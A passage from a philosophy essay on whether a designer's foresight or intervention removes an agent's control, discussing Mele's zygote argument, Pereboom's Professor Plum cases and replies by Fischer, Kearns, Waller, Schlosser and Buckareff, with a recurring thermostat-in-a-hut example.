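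Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they also ask what principles should guide it and mention explanatory and predictive power as candidates. We should include the builder in the frame if we want to know who is responsible for a cold hut, but we can leave her out if we only want to predict what will happen if the wind picks up tonight. Their argument is also informal, and they leave a proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work.

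Even if the choice were arbitrary, that wouldn't support the view that foresight moves control from the device to the builder. The thermostat's classification depends on four choices, none of which concerns what anybody knows: a boundary, a set of variables, a standard for goals and a standard for adapting. Once we fix these, giving the onlooker on the ridge a perfect forecast doesn't change the classification. Redrawing the boundary to include the builder can change it, but we could redraw the boundary whether or not she foresaw anything.

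### Frozen systems that learn

A frozen policy is harder to classify if it can learn while people use it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can learn some things from its prompt, the text it responds to. Suppose that after training has finished, a user tells a model that the two buttons it operates have been swapped. If the model then presses the other button, it is unclear whether it has changed its policy.

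A language model changes its policy when the buttons are swapped if its policy is the way it uses the buttons in this conversation, but not if its policy is the rule that links every possible prompt to a response, because that rule already covered prompts about swapped buttons. Likewise, the learner in the hut revises its rule for the heater, but by a fixed method that its builder installed. We can always describe the learner as following a single fixed policy, since a long enough list of histories and actions could replace it. That is not a good reason to deny that it adapts, because we might also describe a person's ways of learning as fixed at some level.

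MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, with no single cut-off. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Following Dennett, they distinguish creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. The thermostat doesn't adapt to a rewiring during the three nights in the hut, and neither does the builder, who has gone home. The learner adapts within a night, and a line of thermostats might adapt over several years of redesign. Anyone asking who adapts therefore has to specify the period.

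### When explaining a system requires treating it as an agent

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test for free will that doesn't consider how a system was created. On his account, a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, sometimes has more than one possible action to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. List counts a system as meeting these conditions if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it does.

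List says a system has causal control when its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes the difference to his raising his arm if he wouldn't raise it without the intention, and would still raise it with the intention in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to be a good candidate for what makes the difference, because his arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently.

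List thinks we over-interpret a thermostat if we say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, since a description of its mechanism explains the switching equally well. He says the same of a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best one, because we can describe it instead as a device with a rule that takes each board position to the next. In practice, we have no such alternative for human beings. Political scientists, for example, explain how people vote by assuming that voters have options and choose among them for reasons.

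List doesn't ask who made a system. He denies that free will requires control over everything that formed one's character, noting that no judge demands this before holding somebody to a contract. He also accepts that a free choice can be predictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes, but the choice is still his. In his view, free will is compatible with determinism too. A system's complete physical state may allow only one next step even when a description of its beliefs and aims allows several, and he thinks the second description is the one that matters for choice.

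Kenton and colleagues would count the learner as an agent, but List's test would probably exclude it, because we can explain its records and revisions mechanically. The thermostat fails both tests. Including the builder helps with Kenton and colleagues' test but not with List's, because we need her beliefs and aims to explain why she installed this thermostat, but not to explain why it switches at 21:10. Sven Nyholm suggests that machines act only in collaboration with the people who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. List replies that a system can make its own choices even if it needs a prompt to start, much as an animal's agency can be on hold while it hibernates. The builder who foresees the outcome only initiates, since she goes home before there is anything to supervise.

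Foresight could still be a problem for List's test, because what counts as indispensable may depend on who is explaining. Diana might predict Ernie's act by calculating the motion of every particle in his body, without using the idea of a choice. If the test were only about prediction, Ernie would count as an agent for his neighbours but only as a mechanism for Diana. List could answer that Diana can predict what Ernie will do without understanding why. To say what difference his reasons make, she would have to describe those reasons, and particle positions are too specific to capture them. This is a good answer, but it may also make the chess computer count as an agent, since changing how it scores positions changes its moves in a way that its goals explain neatly. List partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that if the computer's rule has to refer to its goals, the mechanical description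 may not have eliminated choice.

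## Is an agent in control if its whole life was planned before it existed?

Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) tells a story about Diana, a designer who foresees everything, and Ernie, an agent with excellent self-control. Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She deduces from the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic universe that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular arrangement of atoms will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote in a woman called Mary, and it grows into Ernie. Thirty years later, he thinks over what to do, judges that a certain act would be best, and performs it because of that judgement.

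Mele makes Ernie as capable as possible. Ernie is mentally healthy, deliberates reliably from good information and regularly exercises self-control. Nobody has forced any relevant attitude on him, and any values he couldn't give up play no part in moving him to act. Mele has proposed conditions that a compatibilist could accept as enough for acting freely, and Ernie meets a version of them. Mele then widens Diana's plan to cover everything Ernie ever does, so nobody can reply that he is free in the acts she didn't plan.

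Diana's foresight can't have removed Ernie's self-control, because she deduced that he would deliberate, reach a judgement and act on it. If he had acted like a sleepwalker, her prediction would have been wrong. The dispute is about whether this kind of self-control is enough for freedom. Philosophers who think it isn't may still say that Ernie lacks control, but by "control" they mean the freedom that responsibility requires, not the ability to guide his actions by his own judgement.

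### The zygote argument

Mele builds an argument for incompatibilism on the story:

1. Because of how his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
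3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele doesn't endorse this argument, but it keeps him from endorsing compatibilism. He is undecided about the premise concerning Ernie, which depends mostly on how readers react to the story. He mentions one defense of it, taken from Thomas Kapitan, that someone has deliberately caused Ernie to behave as he does, much as robot designers program their machines' responses. It is unclear from this comparison whether the problem is the programming, the purpose behind it, or the fact that it works deterministically.

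To support the no-difference premise, Mele describes a second deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary at the same time, but in the normal way. The resulting man, whom we can call the unplanned Ernie, lives exactly the life that Ernie lives. Neither man had any say in what caused his zygote, the state of the rest of the universe at that time, or the laws of nature. It is hard to see how one could be free and the other not merely because a goddess assembled one zygote and natural processes assembled the other.

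### Starting from ordinary parents

Mele sees no way to reject the no-difference premise, so he advises compatibilists to deny that Ernie is unfree. Fischer denies it, using the series of cases in which two ordinary parents' attitudes become increasingly like Diana's. He judges that the parents' intentions don't affect whether their son is responsible thirty years later, and concludes that Diana's intentions don't affect whether Ernie is responsible either.

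Fischer calls the outcome a "dialectical stalemate" because a reader could also go through the series in reverse, starting with Diana. He compares it with scepticism about the external world. If we start with our inability to rule out that we are brains in vats, we end up doubting nearly everything, but if we start with plain facts we take ourselves to know, we reject the doubt. He thinks neither Diana's case nor the parents' case is a better starting point, so each weakens the other.

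Some philosophers say that even if the argument fails, it makes compatibilism harder to accept, because compatibilists must now call Ernie free. Fischer answers that if Ernie is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, a compatibilist who calls him free accepts nothing new. This should reassure someone who already has good reasons to be a compatibilist. But someone who is undecided could just as well conclude that neither Ernie nor an ordinary person in a deterministic world is free, and Fischer grants that the parents' case gives her no positive reason to think otherwise.

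The parents also differ from Diana in what they know. In the later cases, they time the conception believing this will ensure how Ernie behaves. He does behave that way, but real parents couldn't know that he would, and Fischer doesn't say that his do. So the series mainly tests whether the parents' intentions and confidence matter. Fischer's companion pair of cases tests foresight better, because replacing the mindless robot with Diana adds all her knowledge without changing the zygote or Ernie's life. Fischer's verdict doesn't change between those cases either.

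### What would make Ernie unfree?

In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) considers four readings of the word "because" in the premise about Ernie and argues that none gives a good argument once we add the no-difference premise.

On one reading, Ernie is unfree because earlier events determined everything he does. Only people who are already incompatibilists would accept this, so the argument would be circular.

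Another explanation is that determinism and Diana's manipulation together make Ernie unfree. (Mele doesn't call it manipulation, because Ernie didn't yet exist, but Kearns thinks the choice of word doesn't matter.) If both are needed to make someone unfree, then ordinary people in a deterministic world differ from Ernie in the way the no-difference premise denies, because nobody manipulates them. If determinism is enough by itself, then the combination doesn't explain why Ernie is unfree.

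To test whether manipulation alone makes Ernie unfree, Kearns describes a case with manipulation but no determinism, based partly on Mele's changes to Derk Pereboom's manipulation cases. Diana builds Ernie with a small chance, every few seconds, of becoming incapacitated. If that never happens, he will do everything she has planned. He is never incapacitated, so he carries out the whole plan, although nothing determined that he would. Kearns doubts that this Ernie is unfree. Even if he is, Mele's defence of the no-difference premise no longer applies, because it relied on the past and the laws of nature fixing everything Ernie does. Kearns suggests that this Ernie might be unfree because he is another agent's tool, which ordinary people in a deterministic world are not.

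The remaining reading leaves the explanation open. We simply find it obvious that Ernie is unfree and then notice that he is like everyone else in a deterministic world. But if Diana's success isn't what prompts the reaction, Kearns says, other determined agents should seem unfree even when nobody has successfully planned their lives. He gives four cases to show that they don't:

- Diana miscalculates, and Ernie's life is nothing like the one she planned.
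- Diana makes the zygote without planning Ernie's life or predicting what he will do.
- Ernie finds out that Diana created him, and he lives the life she planned only because he is immensely grateful to her.
- Ernie finds out about the plan, rebels, and lives an entirely different life.

In each case Ernie is an ideal agent in a deterministic world, and Kearns thinks that only a committed incompatibilist would call him unfree. This is good evidence that many readers of Mele's story react to a secret plan that works, but weaker evidence that the rebel is free. His rebellion follows from the past and the laws just as strictly as the original Ernie's act does, and a reader who admires him may have lost sight of that. Kearns also doesn't give the rebel any ability that the original Ernie lacks, since the original Ernie might also have rebelled if he had heard about the plan.

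Kearns argues only that if the original Ernie is unfree, that gives us no good reason to conclude that everyone else in a deterministic world is unfree too. He doesn't say whether Ernie is free.

### Does Diana only reveal the problem?

Patrick Todd defends the argument by changing it. He drops the clause beginning with "because", leaving only the premise that Ernie is neither free nor responsible. He also distinguishes what makes Ernie unfree from what helps us see that he is unfree. If someone holds a smoking match near the wall of the hut, the drifting smoke may reveal a draught that was already there. For Todd, Diana is like the match. She takes nothing away from Ernie, but thinking about her helps us notice something that makes him unfree, and that also makes the unplanned Ernie unfree.

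If Todd is right, Kearns's cases of failed plans don't settle much. They only remove the match, and the draught could still be there.

In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser defends Kearns's objection as a dilemma for manipulation arguments in general. If the manipulation helps to make the agent unfree, the story can't show that determinism alone is enough. If it doesn't, there should be other stories in which determinism alone clearly makes someone unfree, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can find one that doesn't assume incompatibilism.

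Against Todd, Schlosser says that we should start to doubt a verdict if the part of the story that prompts it isn't what would make it true. The match shows why this is fair. We trust the smoke because we can check for draughts in other ways, such as by feeling for cold air or sealing the gap, but nobody has a similar check on whether Ernie is unfree that both sides would accept. Todd could say that a vivid case sometimes makes people notice a threat they had overlooked, but a compatibilist can explain the reaction equally well by saying that Diana's plan distracts us from how Ernie makes up his mind.

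Todd has since offered another version of the argument, about who is entitled to blame Ernie. He contends that a manipulator who gets someone in a deterministic world to do wrong has no standing to blame that person. He thinks the best explanation is that incompatibilism is true, so the wrongdoer isn't blameworthy at all. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* replies that a compatibilist can better explain why the manipulator lacks standing. One possible explanation is that the manipulator is complicit in the wrong. A man who hires a burglar has no standing to blame him for the burglary, but the householder does, and the burglar is still blameworthy.

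Todd defends the zygote argument and Fischer rejects it, but neither thinks that Diana's foresight or her plan deprives Ernie of anything. They disagree only about whether Ernie would have been free without her.

### A correlation or an explanation?

Mickelson (2015) argues in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its two premises. If Ernie is unfree and doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in deterministic worlds, then none of those people are free. But Mele's original conclusion was that determinism "precludes" free action, which means that determinism is what makes them unfree, and the premises don't establish that. Similarly, even if every hut with a tin roof is cold, the tin may not be the cause, because huts with slate roofs may be just as cold.

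Mickelson's rival explanation is that Ernie is unfree because of what philosophers call constitutive luck, meaning that what a person is like is due to factors beyond her control. Galen Strawson argues that to be free, a person would have to have made herself the kind of person she is, starting from nothing, and that nobody could do this. Ernie didn't make himself, but neither did anyone else, and this would be true even if the laws of nature left some things to chance. If constitutive luck makes Ernie unfree, then determinism is irrelevant and nobody is free in any world.

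Mele has changed the argument several times. In a 2012 version, he dropped the explanation of why Ernie wasn't responsible from the premise about Ernie, but still concluded that determinism precludes responsibility, at least for people who develop from normal human zygotes. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, reports that she raised her objection in 2012 while commenting on Mele's paper at a workshop. In the version he published in 2013, Mele concludes only that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is morally responsible for anything. In 2019 he also changed the no-difference premise to the conditional that if Ernie isn't responsible, neither is any such human being.

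Mickelson accepts that the 2013 and 2019 versions of the argument are valid. But they don't show what makes people unfree, and she holds that anyone who wants to use Ernie's case to show that determinism makes people unfree must argue that it best explains why he isn't free.

Gabriel De Marco suggested that it would be enough to add instead the premise that it is possible for somebody to act freely. This would exclude Strawson's view, on which nobody could. Mickelson replies that the premises still don't explain why people in deterministic worlds are unfree, since that might be a fact with no explanation. She is right about the logic, but De Marco's premise makes the original conclusion much more plausible. If people could be free in some worlds but never in deterministic ones, determinism would be the obvious candidate explanation.

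Mickelson mentions Diana's foreknowledge as one feature of the story that might explain why Ernie is unfree. But nobody foresees what the unplanned Ernie will do, so if he is just as unfree as the planned Ernie, Diana's foreknowledge can be at most a second, redundant reason for the planned Ernie's lack of freedom.

### Does it matter that somebody intended Ernie's act?

Robyn Waller rejects the no-difference premise because Diana has what Waller calls an effective intention. In the weaker of the two senses she distinguishes, an intention is effective if what the person intends happens. On her principle, someone deserves less blame or praise for an act if another agent effectively intends them to do it and intervenes to bring it about, unless they deliberately got that agent to intend it. The reduction may be slight if a friend suggests something the person was already inclined to do. It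 is large for Ernie, because Diana's intervention dictates everything he does, while the unplanned Ernie's blame isn't reduced at all.

Waller supports the principle with an example of two shoplifters. Hanna's mother trained her from childhood to steal from shops, so Hanna often feels the urge to steal, although she can resist it if a police officer is nearby. Anna has never stolen before, but gives in once to the urge to steal a bracelet. Hanna seems less blameworthy. Waller argues that this is because much more would have had to be different for Hanna to hold back than for Anna, who might have done so if she had liked the bracelet slightly less.

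The example shows that her mother's training matters because of its effect on Hanna, which is not the conclusion Waller needs. Hanna would find it just as hard to resist if she had picked up the habit from neighbours who didn't care what became of her. Diana's intention makes no such difference to Ernie, since he and his unplanned twin have the same brain and the same habits, and either would refuse if given the same sort of reason. Waller holds that more would have to be different for Ernie to refuse than for his twin. This may be true if we count the changes Diana would have to make to her plan, but those are facts about Diana, not about how Ernie responds to reasons.

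De Marco and Cyr note that views which focus on the manipulator typically have trouble with cases in which a natural force takes the manipulator's place. The unplanned Ernie is such a case for Waller. She can say that he is fully responsible because nobody intended his act, but she then has to explain why somebody's intention matters so much when it makes no difference to Ernie himself.

Schlosser also rejects the no-difference premise, but his argument is about how the zygote fits the life ahead of it. A zygote has very few properties compared with everything a person encounters in thirty years, so Diana couldn't guarantee Ernie's act by placing it at just any place and time. She has to match it to circumstances that will shape him at every step as she plans, whereas nobody does this in an ordinary deterministic world. Schlosser calls what Diana does indirect manipulation because she changes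 neither Ernie nor his surroundings once the zygote exists.

To show that indirect manipulation matters, Schlosser introduces Eduard, who came into the world in the normal way. Diana knows that in a certain situation Eduard will make a promise and break it, and she arranges that situation. Eduard seems as responsible as he would have been if the situation had arisen by chance, since it merely brings out the character he already has. Other circumstances form a person's character, especially in childhood, and some transform it later in ways for which the person is partly responsible. Schlosser thinks that Diana could arrange all the situations that only bring out Eduard's character, and perhaps some of the others, without making him unfree. But if she arranged every circumstance that formed or transformed his character, so that he would act as she planned, Schlosser thinks Eduard would be neither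 free nor responsible, and he says the same of Ernie.

If Schlosser is right, compatibilists are in a better position than if they rely on Fischer's reply, because they can agree that Ernie is unfree without facing the objection that ordinary people are in the same position. But his case rests on his intuition about Eduard, and a reader who starts from Fischer's example of the parents may not share it. Eduard could have met exactly the same circumstances by chance, and he would then have recognised the same reasons and found the same temptations hard to resist. Schlosser doesn't think this defeats his argument, because existing compatibilist theories may lack a condition that excludes indirect manipulation. Such a condition might correctly specify when to hold people responsible, but it wouldn't show that Eduard controls his actions any less well when Diana arranges his childhood than when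 nobody does.

Schlosser's view gives foresight a larger role than Waller's first statement of her principle does. Nobody could reliably match a zygote to thirty years of circumstances without knowing what those circumstances would be.

### Separating foresight from choice and intention

In Mele's story, Diana foresees what Ernie will do, and she chooses his zygote because she wants him to do it. We can test whether foresight matters by changing her foresight, her choice and her motive one at a time.

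Suppose first that Diana foresees everything but didn't choose the zygote. It forms in Mary in the normal way, and Diana examines it, deduces what Ernie will do, and leaves it alone. She is like the onlooker on the ridge. Schlosser has no objection to this case, because Diana hasn't matched anything to anything. Waller discusses a version in which Diana also wants the act and doesn't interfere for that reason. She finds it plausible that Ernie deserves as much blame as he would if Diana had intended nothing. She compares Diana to a man who knows that a colleague is about to steal from the open office safe and leaves it open because he wants the theft to happen, which makes the thief no less to blame.

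This is a sensible verdict, but it makes Waller's view of the original case harder to defend. In one version of the case, the zygote is already in place, while in another Diana has to put an identical one there. She knows and wants the same things in both, and Ernie's life is the same. On Waller's principle, Ernie deserves much less blame in the second version, only because Diana had to act to get what she wanted.

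Diana might instead choose the zygote without foresight. In Kearns's version, she neither plans nor predicts Ernie's life, and neither Waller's principle nor Schlosser's objection applies. But she might also want Ernie to perform a particular act, pick an arrangement of atoms at random, and happen to get the right one. Schlosser's objection still seems not to apply, since she got the right zygote by luck rather than by matching it to its circumstances.

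Whether Waller's principle covers the lucky choice depends on what counts as an effective intention. She imagines a fertility specialist who knows as much as Diana but is so easily distracted that the people she creates do what she intends only 5 per cent of the time. If an intention is effective whenever the intended act occurs, then foresight isn't needed, because the specialist's rare successes reduce the blame those people deserve, and so does Diana's lucky guess. For readers who think such a success is too lucky to count as intentional, Waller offers a stricter reading on which the designer must bring the act about intentionally. Foresight matters on that reading because it makes Diana's success more than a fluke.

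Finally, suppose that Diana foresees a different act from the one she wanted. She would like Ernie to keep a promise, but she deduces that the only zygote she can make will grow into a man who breaks it. She makes it anyway, because Mary wants a child. If creating an agent and foreseeing his act were enough to remove his control, Ernie would have no control over breaking the promise, since Diana made him and knew as much as in the original story. But Waller's principle doesn't reduce his blame, because Diana never intended him to break the promise. Schlosser's view is harder to apply, because he describes indirect manipulation as arranging things so that they go as planned. Diana knew how the zygote would interact with its circumstances, but the result isn't what she planned.

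The table sets out whether Diana's role makes Ernie less free or responsible than he would be without her. Most of the answers for the three variations are inferences from each philosopher's reasons, because only some of these cases have close counterparts in their work.

| | Original story | Foresees, but did not choose | Chooses without foresight | Foresees an act she did not want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
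| Fischer | No | No | No | No |
| Kearns | Left open | No | No | No |
| Todd | No | No | No | No |
| Mickelson, if constitutive luck is the explanation | No | No | No | No |
| Waller | Yes | No | Only if she intended the act and a lucky success counts | No |
| Schlosser | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

Ernie may still be unfree even if his designer's foresight doesn't remove his control. Todd thinks Ernie is unfree in all four cases because his world is deterministic, and on Strawson's view he would be unfree whatever his world was like.

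The strongest remaining case that foresight matters rests on comparing a Diana who calculates what Ernie will do with a Diana who guesses. Both want the same act, and both assemble the same zygote in the same circumstances. On Schlosser's view, and on the stricter reading of Waller's principle, only the calculating Diana makes Ernie less free or less blameworthy. This has some plausibility if the complaint is that she has used him as a tool, since a person who succeeds by a wild guess has hardly used anything skilfully. It is much less plausible as a claim about how well Ernie controls himself. He deliberates the same way in both cases and would respond the same way to a new reason, so his self-control can't depend on whether Diana calculated the outcome thirty years earlier.

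## Does it matter whether the designer keeps intervening or only sets the start?

Diana never intervenes again after she puts Ernie's zygote in place, whereas someone flying a drone by remote control must keep controlling it until it lands. In *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, a Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview, Dennett imagines making a remotely operated drone fly itself by moving the operator's powers of control on board. He asks what the drone would need before anyone could cut its "puppet strings" and leave it autonomous.

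Distance is one reason for a designer to stop intervening after the start. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a craft landing there comes down through the atmosphere in about seven. By the time controllers on Earth had learned that it was drifting and sent a correction, it would usually have landed or crashed. So the builders have to put the sensors on board, along with a rule for using them.

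In the hut, delayed readings make the temperature harder to control. In the earlier model, the thermostat kept the variance of the temperature error at s², the variance of a single weather disturbance. Suppose instead that an operator in the valley works the heater by radio, and her latest reading is always d steps old. If she tracks the corrections she has sent, she can cancel everything except the last d disturbances, which she hasn't heard about, and the one that strikes during the current step. The variance is then (d + 1)s², so a three-step delay makes it four times the thermostat's. If she ignores her past corrections and responds only to the latest reading, even a one-step delay makes each disturbance set off a temperature swing that never dies away.

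A builder with a perfect forecast could send every correction ahead of time, so signal delay forces builders to give up remote control only if they can't foresee what the craft will meet. Diana could foresee everything, yet she still made a man who controls his own actions.

People also have to prepare some of their own actions in advance. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) replies to the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who argues that events in the brain make our choices for us and that we can't inspect or influence them. Dennett points out that once a serve is coming, a tennis player can't influence the unconscious machinery that determines whether she returns it with a lob or a hard backhand. Her strokes are still voluntary and under her indirect control, because she can influence that machinery at other times, for instance by reminding herself what to do. A designer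 who only sets the start might claim the same kind of indirect control. But the player sees where her shots land and can practise differently next week. Diana lacks even this slow feedback, because she makes only one Ernie and learns nothing from him that she could use.

### A rival at the controls

Harris compares the causes of our choices to a puppeteer. Dennett thinks this confuses the environment with a competitor, and he borrows an example from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can decide what to do by considering only probabilities and what he wants. Once a second person arrives, he also has to consider what she intends, what she can find out about him, and how she will respond to what he does. Dennett accepts that other people can threaten our free will when they try to read our minds and covertly influence our beliefs. Sunlight bouncing off a ripe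 apple may cause someone to pick it, but the sunlight doesn't adjust to make her pick it if she walks past.

In his Amherst lecture, Dennett says that people need to keep their thinking private to protect themselves from anyone who would turn them into puppets, but that they don't need to be absolutely unpredictable. In poker, for example, an opponent who knows what a player will do next can exploit that knowledge only while he still has bets to make. Diana knew Ernie's thoughts better than any opponent could, but she last intervened before he had any.

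Gideon Yaffe gives a related reason to think that a manipulator can take away freedom that bad luck would leave intact. In one of his examples, discussed by De Marco and Cyr, a captor raises a child in a dark room so that he will grow up docile and never try to overthrow a certain monarch. Another child grows up in similar conditions through sheer misfortune. If the unlucky child started to develop an independent streak, no one would step in to stop it. If the captive did, the captor would try to get rid of it, so the captive has fewer possible lives open to him. Yaffe also describes a monarch who is determined to prevent any rescue but can't get his servants to obey. This monarch doesn't undermine the captive's freedom, so on Yaffe's view a manipulator must be able to correct the victim as well as want to.

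De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if she monitors the victim after her first intervention, is ready to step in again, and could fairly reliably succeed. They doubt that the manipulator being online fully explains why manipulated people seem unfree. If the psychologists who gave Sweet Sally a murderer's values had all died as soon as they finished, she would seem no less excused. Black, on the other hand, watches Jones throughout and could step in at any moment, yet many people judge Jones responsible.

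De Marco and Cyr consider a reply on Yaffe's behalf, that sufficiently capable manipulators do their monitoring in advance. They plan for anything that might throw the victim off course, so their work is done even if they die immediately afterwards. As in the hut, though, foresight replaces correction only for the circumstances that will in fact arise. Suppose the captor foresees that no rescuer will come, finishes his work and dies. The captive will turn out just as docile as if the captor had lived. But if a rescuer had come, a living captor would have driven her away, whereas a dead one couldn't have stopped the captive from leaving with her. The captive may be too damaged to want to leave, but then his upbringing has limited him, and it would have done so just as much if the captor had foreseen nothing.

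### Four versions of Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, who thinks that determinism rules out moral responsibility, built a well-known argument on the difference between continuing to intervene and arranging things beforehand. He denies that the difference matters. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out a recent version. Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White, and in every case he meets several conditions that compatibilists have proposed as enough for acting freely. He acts in character, he endorses the desires that move him, he responds to a reasonable range of reasons, and he can regulate what he does in the light of moral ones. Only the history of his decision varies:

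1. Neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain from a distance press a button just before he starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. Without the button he would not have done so.
2. Neuroscientists create Plum and program him to reason selfishly much of the time. They don't manipulate him directly, and his selfish reasons eventually lead him to kill White.
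3. Plum's family and community train him so rigorously that he often reasons selfishly, with the same result.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world and kills White for selfish reasons.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that the Plum with the button is not responsible. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases gives a principled reason to hold Plum responsible in one but not the other. It would follow that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases because factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. He tests this explanation by replacing the scientists with a machine that came into existence spontaneously, without a designer. He still judges that Plum is not responsible, so on his view neither the scientists' purpose nor their foresight explains the verdict.

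The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an earlier version in which the manipulators stimulate the agent's brain electronically and cause each decision from moment to moment. In the next case they tinker "from a temporal distance", and the agent then lives what looks like a normal life until the day of the murder. In the hut, this would be like installing a thermostat instead of working the heater by hand. Pereboom later replaced constant stimulation with a single press of a button, so even in his first case the scientists may act only once. But they still act on Plum as he is just before he decides.

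The button case also differs from the programming case in that the button overrides a man who would otherwise have let White live, while the programmed Plum never had another character. A reader who judges the two cases differently could be responding to that difference or to whether the designer keeps intervening. To separate them, suppose that scientists operate once on a gentle man of twenty so that he will commit a murder at fifty, and then leave him alone. He seems about as excusable as Sally, even though nobody interferes with him for thirty years. This suggests that replacing a person's existing character does more to excuse him than continuing to intervene.

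Even if Pereboom is right that the programmed Plum is no more to blame than the Plum under constant stimulation, the two may not have the same control. The programmed Plum might have spared White if she had given him a good enough reason. Under constant stimulation, Plum would have spared her only if his manipulators had let him.

### Hard and soft replies

Compatibilists resist the argument in two ways, which Michael McKenna has named. A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated agent is relevantly like an ordinary one and concludes that he is free and responsible. McKenna, who defends this reply, starts with the ordinary Plum. If determinism alone gives us no good reason to excuse him, and the training and programming add nothing relevant, then we have no good reason to excuse the trained or the programmed Plum. Pereboom argues in the opposite direction, from the manipulated Plum to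 the ordinary one. Fischer's critics can reverse his series about the parents in the same way. The hard-line reply is easiest to accept for the three Plums who guide their own deliberation, and much harder for one whose every decision comes from electrodes.

A soft-line reply looks for a difference between the agents in the series. As *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* explains, anyone who gives this reply must hold that some of the agents fail to meet a plausible compatibilist condition on responsibility.

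The condition might concern the agent's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts weight, which depends only on how an object is now, with sunburn, which must have been caused by the sun. Frankfurt treats responsibility as similar to weight, and so takes the hard line that a manipulated agent can still be responsible. Michael Bratman's account includes the past, because it explains a person's intentions partly by the longer plans and commitments to which they belong. If strangers replace someone's commitments overnight, her new intentions are no longer connected to what she had been working towards. But if the manipulators program her at birth, they can include lifelong plans in the program, and she may then meet Bratman's condition.

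Even if responsibility depends on an agent's history, control seems to depend more on the agent's present state. The timer controlled the hut's temperature no better when its builder calculated the list than when she guessed it. So a soft-liner who finds a flaw in Plum's history may have shown why we shouldn't blame him without showing that he controls his actions any less.

### When the process runs through someone else

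Buckareff's soft-line reply concerns control more directly. He argues that pressing the button prevents Plum from exercising any agency, and that this distinguishes the first case from the other three.

He begins with a standard theory that an act is intentional if suitable mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson's example of a climber shows why the cause must work "in the right way". The climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would give him what he wants, but he didn't let go intentionally.

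The route from intention to movement can also go wrong by passing through another person. Christopher Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and then chooses to produce the nerve impulses to carry them out. The man's arm goes where he meant it to, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves. John Bishop calls this heteromesial deviance. The same thing could happen in the hut if someone cut the wire between the thermostat and the heater, and a neighbour watched the thermostat's signal and worked the heater by hand. The heater would run at the usual times as long as she chose to follow the signal, but she would be controlling it.

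Buckareff thinks the scientists do to Plum's deciding what Peacocke's neurophysiologist does to the man's arm. Plum intends to make up his mind. The scientists detect this and intervene in the brain activity that makes up his deciding, to ensure that he settles on murder. On Buckareff's theory, an agent must both start the process in response to his own reasons and guide it until he has carried out his intention. Plum starts it, but the scientists guide it. Buckareff adds that it doesn't matter whether the process is deterministic, since the scientists would still be guiding it if the button only made murder more likely.

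Something can come between an agent's intention and its result without removing the agent's control. If Plum had suffered brain damage and surgeons had fitted an implant that did the work of the missing tissue, his decisions would still be his own. If the scientists had pledged to do whatever would help Plum achieve his own goals, they would be like the implant, and Buckareff thinks that they and Plum would share responsibility for the decision.

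Buckareff's comparison fits constant stimulation better than it fits the button. After the scientists press the button, Plum still considers his reasons and reaches a conclusion. Similarly, a neighbour who turns the thermostat's dial just before dusk affects what happens all night, but the thermostat still does the switching. Buckareff answers that the scientists guarantee the outcome by making Plum weigh his reasons in a particular way. But their guarantee depends partly on their knowing how Plum will respond. If lightning had made the same change in his brain, Plum would have deliberated in the same way. No other agent would have been involved, so Buckareff would seem to have no objection to saying that Plum decided. It is hard to believe that whether Plum decides could depend on whether scientists or lightning made him more selfish beforehand.

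Buckareff deliberately says little about designers who act only at the start. He isn't sure that a soft-line reply is best for the programmed Plum or for Ernie, and he finds McKenna's hard line attractive. If these agents have lost anything, it seems to him to be their freedom and not their agency.

Buckareff's argument applies to an absent designer who leaves behind something that overrides the agent, but not obviously to one who makes an agent and lets it run. He says that a surgeon could undermine someone's agency with an implanted fail-safe device, because the device would carry out the surgeon's intentions by proxy. The surgeon wouldn't have to be present when it did so, and could presumably be dead. The programmed Plum's case seems different. The implant interferes with deliberation that would otherwise have been the person's own, and if we removed it, she would go back to deciding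 for herself. Plum has no other way of deliberating for his program to interfere with, and if we removed everything his creators gave him, there would be no Plum left.

### Bypassing the agent

De Marco and Cyr compare two broader explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree. Psychologists manipulated Sweet Sally to give her the same values as Chuck, a killer. When Chuck was younger, he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, so he freely set out to make himself wholly cruel. Many people blame Chuck for the murder he commits but not Sally for hers.

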